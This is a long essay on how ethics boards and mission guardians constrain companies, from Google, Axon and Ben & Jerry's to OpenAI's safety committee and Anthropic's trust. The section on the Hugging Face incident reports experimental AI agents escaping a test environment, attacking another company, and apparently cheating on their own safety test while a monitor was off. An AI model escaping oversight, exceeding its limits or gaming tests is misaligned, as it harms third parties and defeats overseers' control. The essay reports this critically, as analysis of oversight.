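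These requirements conflict. Employees hear about problems early, but they have careers to protect, and executives can disband their committee. Outsiders can speak more freely but know less. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to create a strong outside board, because it would take power away from the company. They also warned that a weak board could do harm if product teams test less carefully because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

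An internal audit team could help with the information problem. Internal auditors are usually employees who check whether a company's controls work, but they report to the directors, not to the managers they check. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have such a team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the team could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Auditors can't forbid a launch, but they can tell the directors if someone skipped a test. Schuett concedes that auditors slow work down and that senior managers can gain undue influence over them.

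Outside specialists already test some AI models for dangerous abilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was doing similar checks on the companies themselves, including whether they followed their own safety policies. Audits of a model are expensive, and they go out of date quickly because developers release a major new model about every 110 days. Audits of how a company makes decisions are cheaper and stay useful for longer, so the missing checks are among the easier ones to add.

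### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced that eight outsiders would advise it on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, presented the council as a complement to Google's internal reviews. Within a week, according to Time, one person had declined the invitation and Google employees were petitioning against another, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that the choice of a drone company executive had revived concerns about military uses of AI. On April 4, Google added a note to its announcement saying it was ending the council.

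Google's council never judged a product, so the company gave up nothing for safety. The council was to meet four times a year and could only give advice. Google picked the members itself, whereas Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving that choice to a separate committee with enough time and expertise. Employees who objected to one member got the whole council shut down in nine days, which suggests that Google's staff had more influence over the company than its outside advisers would have had.

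### DeepMind's attempt to stay independent

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory founded in 2010, had sought much stronger terms. It sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that Google not use its AI for military purposes and accept an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership, the writer Sebastian Mallaby told Executive Functions. According to 9to5Google, the companies also signed a contract that if DeepMind ever created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, an ethics board would have sole control of it. The companies didn't reveal who sat on the board, though DeepMind's three founders were rumored to be on it.

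This would be an unusually strong power for an ethics board. But as reported, it applied only to AGI, so the board had no clear say over anything DeepMind and Google built before then. The public has never seen the contract, so outsiders can't easily hold Google to it.

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis privately pressed Google for an independent safety board, in an effort called Project Mario. DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that they proposed a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofits use. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. A board made up mostly of Google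 executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind answered that it still had "operational autonomy" and its parent company's full support, according to TechYes.

DeepMind's founders had their best chance to insist on a strong board in 2014, when they could have refused to sell to Google. After the sale, Google owned and funded the laboratory and could stop negotiating. The ban on military use looks no more secure, because Google revised its public AI principles in February 2025 and removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

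### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its ethics board longer. It set the board up in 2018 and paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, supplied staff and research. The board met officially twice a year, with contact in between.

At first the board had some influence. In 2019 it advised against matching faces on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop the feature "given the current state of the technology," according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Face matching might have sold well to police departments, so the board may have cost Axon some revenue. But San Francisco had banned police use of the technology the month before, and other cities were considering bans,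 so Axon also faced the prospect of regulation. Its restraint had ended by December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

The board's hardest test was a drone armed with a Taser, which Axon told the members about in 2021. They considered the project for more than a year. In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The members knew that Axon could ignore them, so they also worked out what safeguards a trial would need.

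Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced a far bigger plan, which was to station Taser drones and surveillance cameras in schools and other public places to stop mass shootings. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to announce the plan without consulting the board, which its operating principles required.

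Nine members, a large majority of the board, resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now lost faith in the company. Axon said it had paused work on the drone and had meant only to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Seven months later, the former members published a report criticizing the project (Policing Project, 2023). By September 2023, Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

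The resignations and public criticism achieved what the vote had not. But the members could resign only once, and leaving ended their early access to Axon's plans. Axon replaced them with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. The old board had expertise, some money and, for most of its existence, good information, but it had no veto and could not enforce even its right to be consulted.

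### Who decides at the largest technology companies now?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI mostly rely on their own executives and staff for safety decisions. Google's 2025 safety policy for advanced models refers decisions about dangerous abilities to internal councils. DeepMind's chief operating officer has co-chaired one of them, the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, has led another. Under Microsoft's 2025 policy, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on releasing a high-risk model, although the policy also provides for internal audit and board oversight. At Meta, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, test it further or require more safeguards. xAI's 2025 policy makes individual employees, rather than a committee, responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. None of the four policies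 specifies how many people take part in each decision or reserves a deciding seat for outsiders.

Schuett and colleagues say DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. There is no sign that the committee had to overrule anyone. A company's directors could overrule its executives, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. Meta's Oversight Board is independent enough to reverse his staff's decisions about posts, but it cannot stop the company from releasing an AI model.

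DeepMind's position inside Google has also become less certain. In August 2026 an engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Google denied that power was shifting to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under another leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu. DeepMind has no separate legal structure that would stop Google from reducing that autonomy.

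### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave its mission guardians many of the protections that Axon's board lacked. Fried and Reiter describe the case in detail, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board with 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them.

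Ben & Jerry's independent directors were mainly responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity. They could block uses of the company's trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, but Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

For two decades, Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private. In a 2022 lawsuit, the directors said that the chief executive had wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and that Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that it would devastate the local economy. If that is accurate, the directors overrode the chief executive, and no regulator seems to have been involved.

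In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors opposed the licensee's sales in the West Bank and other territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Israeli law didn't allow the licensee to refuse customers there while serving customers within those borders. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a line to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors then told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

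Politicians and investors criticized Unilever, and at least six American states told their pension funds to sell its securities. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, including in the disputed territory. The directors' attempt to end those sales had helped make them permanent. The directors sued Unilever, which agreed in a settlement to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The two sides were soon back in court over whether Unilever had complied with the settlement.

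In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed Anuradha Mittal, the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors left in January 2026 rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. The former directors have challenged the changes in court. Unless they win, their protection from removal will have lasted about 25 years.

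### Can guardians do too much?

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, because the company needs money from investors and work from employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors can't dismiss them and nobody can pay them according to how well they serve a mission as broad as benefiting society. Guardians may therefore hurt both investors and their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble." Their two examples are Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. At OpenAI, Sam Altman soon returned after directors fired him in 2023, and most of those directors lost their seats.

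Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicted with profit. Two of these arrangements failed. At the third company, Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can end the arrangement. Three companies are far too few to show how common such failures are. Even at Ben & Jerry's, the arrangement worked tolerably for two decades before a long dispute began in 2021.

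The damage to Unilever is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that its stock lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but the company had just released disappointing financial results. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when many other things affected the price. Unilever's chief executive did announce his retirement in 2022, but the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite for this mentions an activist investor and a "GSK debacle," a reference to Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

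One could also draw the opposite lesson from the dispute. The directors had too little power to end the sales, because Unilever could transfer the Israeli business without them. On that reading, a company that wants an effective safety board should make sure management can't get around the board's veto, for example by releasing the same model through a subsidiary.

The breadth of the mission matters too. Ben & Jerry's agreement with Unilever listed 11 social priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. Fried and Reiter argue that taking a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside these priorities. A committee that decides whether a model passed its safety tests has less room to go beyond its mandate. But a duty to make AI benefit all of humanity is at least as broad as any of Ben & Jerry's priorities, so the warning applies more to guardians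 with a general mission than to committees with a narrow technical task.

Unilever's investors bore much of the cost when the ice cream directors overreached, but people outside the company might suffer if an AI company's guardians failed to stop a dangerous launch. Fried and Reiter recognize that AI could threaten humanity and say they don't know whether powerful guardians at OpenAI are good for society. They add that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little, because competitors without guardians can pursue whatever those companies give up.

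### Companies that foundations own

Supporters of mission guardians can point to successful companies controlled by foundations or trusts. At the American chocolate maker Hershey, a trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes. The foundation that controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk must give the company a stable base, and it also funds medical research. The trust and the foundation both need their companies to keep making money, so Fried and Reiter see little conflict between them and ordinary investors.

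Hershey's trustees did once clash with a public interest. In 2002 they planned to sell the company for the money, and its share price jumped. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court because a sale might hurt the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion.

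Novo Nordisk's foundation has used its power over the company's directors. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors announced they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how to renew the board. Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, and the foundation wanted it to recover more quickly. This is good evidence that a guardian can replace a board, though the foundation acted for commercial reasons.

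At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no control rights, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. The people who control the company therefore have less reason to chase profit, and no outside investors press them to. Yet Bosch still had to please customers and compete with rivals, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly after it had supplied software that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

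Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. The choices of two former OpenAI leaders seem to fit this prediction. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him as chief executive, both later left to start AI companies. According to Gioino, neither adopted a guardian structure.

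## Has OpenAI's board ever stopped the company?

The nonprofit board's oversight of OpenAI broke down in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), formed the following year, has attracted much less attention but may have achieved more, because it has formally asked OpenAI at least twice to delay a model.

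### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a commercial arm that took money from investors, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled it and chose their own successors. They had the formal power to replace the chief executive, stop a product or close the business, even if investors lost everything.

In 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came from outside. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but didn't name a dangerous model or a safety rule he had broken.

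Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but learned of Altman's firing only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the directors. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned.

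Sutskever also signed the letter, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman returned that week. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors could have refused to give in, but most of the staff might then have gone to Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. The board could have wrecked OpenAI this way, but that would probably not have made anyone safer.

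### Was the dispute about safety?

Several of the people involved had to explain their actions under oath in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's purpose to enrich themselves.

Toner testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. When she joined in 2018, she had believed that OpenAI's structure could resist investor pressure, but that structure relied on executives to keep the board informed.

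Altman denied deceiving anyone. He spoke of a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion," according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

Some of the directors' complaints did concern safety. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. The journalist Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, reported that Altman once told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. She also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that OpenAI's outside directors found out from an employee.

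At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer about this. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. He replied that a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumed that Molo's account was true, since it wasn't his role to decide whether it was.

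If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI had a safety board in 2023 and executives sometimes bypassed it. That would also mean the directors' complaint about honesty was partly about safety, because they couldn't judge whether a model was safe if they couldn't trust what they heard about its reviews.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new directors, reached a different conclusion. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct had not required it.

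### Two readings of the defeat

One reading is that investors and employees with money at stake defeated a safety board. Microsoft had an investment to protect, and many employees owned stakes that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI had collapsed. By 2026 one of them, Josh Achiam, had a stake worth more than $50 million. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She left after hearing at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

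The other reading is that the directors mishandled a dispute about their chief executive's character. They gave the staff little explanation and had not secured the support of Microsoft or senior managers. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and damaged their own mission, since the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left to start possible competitors.

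Both explanations are probably partly right. The board's vague accusation helps explain why the staff turned against it so quickly, and the threat of mass resignation explains why the directors couldn't wait for the staff to calm down. But the episode is a poor test of whether a safety board can stop a dangerous product, because the board wasn't trying to stop one. If the directors had published evidence that a particular model could help someone start a pandemic, employees who wouldn't accept Altman's firing over a charge of dishonesty might still have refused to launch that model, and Microsoft would have found it awkward to hire them to launch it.

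The trial ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. A few days before the verdict, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* had said that neither side was offering a reassuring story about how to govern AI.

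### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would remain in control. The company completed the restructuring that October.

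Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain noted soon afterwards that this right is not exclusive. If somebody else removed a director, the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

A second term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Suppose the directors learn that a new model sometimes deceives its users, and that fixing it would take a month and cost $500 million in sales. The directors of any other PBC could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors cannot consider what stockholders would lose.

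That rule is stricter than anything in Delaware's law on PBCs, but a director who wanted to launch could still argue that holding back might be bad for humanity. The $500 million might have paid for safety research, or a less careful rival might pick up the customers. The rule also covers only safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety or security issues. The mission gives little guidance either. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from its mission statement, although according to the agreement with California, the restructuring left the mission in the nonprofit's founding document unchanged.

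The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit, has more concrete powers. It can require OpenAI to make a model safer or to halt its release, even if the model meets the standards in OpenAI's written policy. The agreement also calls for a contract that would effectively give the committee the right to approve what the company does about safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

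Unilever bypassed the directors of Ben & Jerry's by transferring the Israeli business to someone else. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest commercial partner, seems to have no similar way to bypass OpenAI's board. Altman testified that Microsoft can sell only what OpenAI decides to commercialize, so it would get nothing from research that OpenAI held back for safety reasons.

### The same people on both boards

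The nonprofit's directors are supposed to oversee the PBC's directors, but most of them are the same people. In early September 2026, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Every SSC member except Kolter was therefore also a director of the company whose models the committee was reviewing.

Some directors have other reasons to want OpenAI to do well. In its compliance review that month, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. To address the overlap between the boards, the agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to each board.

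The nonprofit has money at stake as well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of its interest at the end of 2025. If a long delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, or roughly 40 times what it gave away in grants that year. Its directors could have good reasons to worry about that loss, since the nonprofit plans to spend its wealth on things like curing diseases. But a nonprofit responsible for protecting the company's mission will find a costly delay harder to approve if it owns a large part of the company.

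### How voluntary were the terms?

The two attorneys general had a lot of leverage because they could enforce a nonprofit's mission. OpenAI also needed the restructuring to secure half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor.

OpenAI presents the decision to keep the nonprofit in control as more its own than California and Delaware do. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its directors had decided after serious deliberation, consultation with civic leaders and discussions with the attorneys general of both states. Delaware's announcement says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two states. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, described extensive negotiations and the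 concessions his office had secured. The states' version is more convincing because OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, so the nonprofit's continued control is weak evidence of self-restraint.

The SSC has a better claim to be voluntary, because no law required OpenAI to have such a committee. According to the California agreement, the SSC's authority comes from a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review more than three weeks later, on October 9. There was already some political pressure in mid-September, because California's governor was deciding whether to sign an AI safety bill, which he vetoed at the end of the month.

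The states made the arrangement harder to undo. Before the agreement, OpenAI's directors could have abolished the SSC with another resolution. Now the nonprofit has to notify California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The nonprofit's directors could still give up the special shares that let them control the PBC, but they would have to give the state at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

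### Two requests for delay

Kolter, a defense witness, testified on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," had delayed other models many times by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. He also said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety.

This is strong evidence that the SSC has held up releases, because Kolter was under oath and describing events he had taken part in. But he was testifying for OpenAI, to help answer a claim that the company neglected safety, and the public knows almost nothing else about the two requests. Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, what they cost or what had worried the committee. A two-day pause to finish a test would count the same in his tally as a three-month pause.

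The number of models the committee reviewed is also unclear. Kolter joined the board in August 2024. If he was describing his own time there, the committee made its two formal requests over about 21 months, during which OpenAI released more than a dozen models.

The requests for data may have mattered more. A committee doesn't have to accuse anyone of recklessness to hold up its review until it sees certain test results, and executives can avoid the next delay by running the tests earlier. But Kolter's description also fits a routine request for a missing document.

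Nobody objected to the two requests, so it is unclear whether executives had wanted to launch on time. The requests are the closest thing to an override that anyone has documented at OpenAI, but the evidence doesn't yet show that executives were overruled.

The SSC's part in OpenAI's best-known delay is also unclear. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. If executives listened to the researchers, the committee may not have needed to use its power.

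### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI didn't realize its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

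The SSC's power to halt a release did not apply, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. But the committee is also responsible for overseeing how the company develops models, and it might have wanted to review several decisions that OpenAI's staff had made. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 employees linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company fixed the problem and resumed testing three days later.

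Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It notes that OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company, but later acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems had not been running on these tests. OpenAI called the incident a possible "warning shot" about losing control of AI. It published a technical report, paused some of its training in August and said the SSC would oversee its investigation. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there was proper supervision, since the critics took many of their facts from OpenAI's own publications.

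It is not known whether the SSC had been told about the earlier warnings before the attack. If it hadn't, its members were in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors, who didn't hear about listeria in the company's ice cream until people were already at risk. If they knew and let the tests resume, they were more like Boeing's safety committee, which received plenty of reports about bad workmanship but didn't prevent the door plug from blowing out. The answer matters because the first problem calls for better reporting and the second for better judgment.

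State governments intervened rather than leaving the matter to the committee. In a letter that the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) sent on August 4, several states described the attack as an attempt by an OpenAI agent to cheat on its own safety test. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

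California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight," and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026) and of stonewalling its investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). California still has to prove these allegations. The defendants include the nonprofit as well as the PBC, so the state is trying to hold the nonprofit responsible for a failure a little over a year after agreeing that it should stay in charge of safety.

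On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside research groups would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for talking to employees and publishing results. If the assessors can report bad news freely, the SSC will have a source of information independent of OpenAI's managers.

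### One year after the agreement

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reviewed each term of the agreement. It rated most terms as met or presumably met, often because there was no public sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially breached: the rule that safety decisions consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent. The campaign acknowledges that it could not see much of the relevant information.

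Its point about staff is the most persuasive. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of those hires worked on overseeing the PBC. Kolter testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, but a committee that relies on the company's employees for its facts will struggle to challenge the company's conclusions. At the trial, Taylor described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization," which is hard to reconcile with the SSC's role.

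The agreement gave OpenAI one year to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it met that deadline about six weeks early. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He had since tested advanced models for the American government. He attends meetings of the PBC's board as a nonvoting observer.

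Christiano gives the SSC a second member who knows the technology well and isn't a director of the PBC. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company's first year under the agreement, called the appointment the bare minimum and noted that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. In a reply to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, another researcher feared that Christiano would no longer speak frankly about AI companies. That could be a real loss, but an outspoken critic outside OpenAI has no right to see its unreleased models or to vote to hold one back.

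The PBC must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. In early November, OpenAI's *Recent news* page did not list one among its latest announcements, and no clear sign of one had appeared elsewhere by early December, though OpenAI may have published it less prominently. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to disclose in the report when and how the SSC had delayed models, and what the committee had known before the attack on Hugging Face.

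## Could Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has a body separate from the company's board to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees elect four of the company's seven directors, and those four could probably stop a launch that the founders and investors wanted. But the trustees can't stop a launch themselves, and their directors have held a working majority only briefly.

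### How the trust works

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage property to further a goal. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust for Anthropic, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this goal mirrors the company's own, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust's most important property is its Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

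Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have picked their successors by majority vote. Terms last one year, and the trustees can renew them without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Management can therefore object to a new trustee but apparently can't block one.

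The company must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force shortly before the company's shares went on sale to the public: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The right to be warned does not include a veto, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees who want to stop something must persuade the directors or replace them.

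To do that well, the trustees need information about the company. Morley and colleagues describe a broad right to request it, which the company can refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. An outside board usually has much weaker rights to information.

The rules on who can sue the trustees are less reassuring. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to complain if trustees neglect their job. Morley and colleagues list only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough as able to sue. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, so they would have a motive to sue trustees for being too strict but little motive to sue them for being too lenient.

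### A slow start

Under the 2023 plan, the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. An earlier version of the trust had been due to elect its first director in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a software executive, didn't join the board until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, joined in February 2026, and in April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. The board had seven seats by then, so his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority.

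That was a year before the final deadline, but the trustees could probably have acted sooner. The old charter also let them elect a majority of the board starting eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated reading of that charter, puts the start date in November 2024. If that is correct, the trustees left their most important power partly unused for about 17 months.

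The trust lost its majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026, and it had still not replaced him in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore couldn't outvote management while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and settling who would control the company afterwards. The trustees may have been happy with the new rules, but their directors were poorly placed to insist on different ones.

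Of the trust's first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving in October 2026. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and had left by October. One seat was empty that month, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

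Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair criticism of its membership, since none of the four trustees made their name studying AI risk. Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need that background, but it would help if they had to decide whether those directors had allowed the release of a dangerous model.

### Five kinds of share

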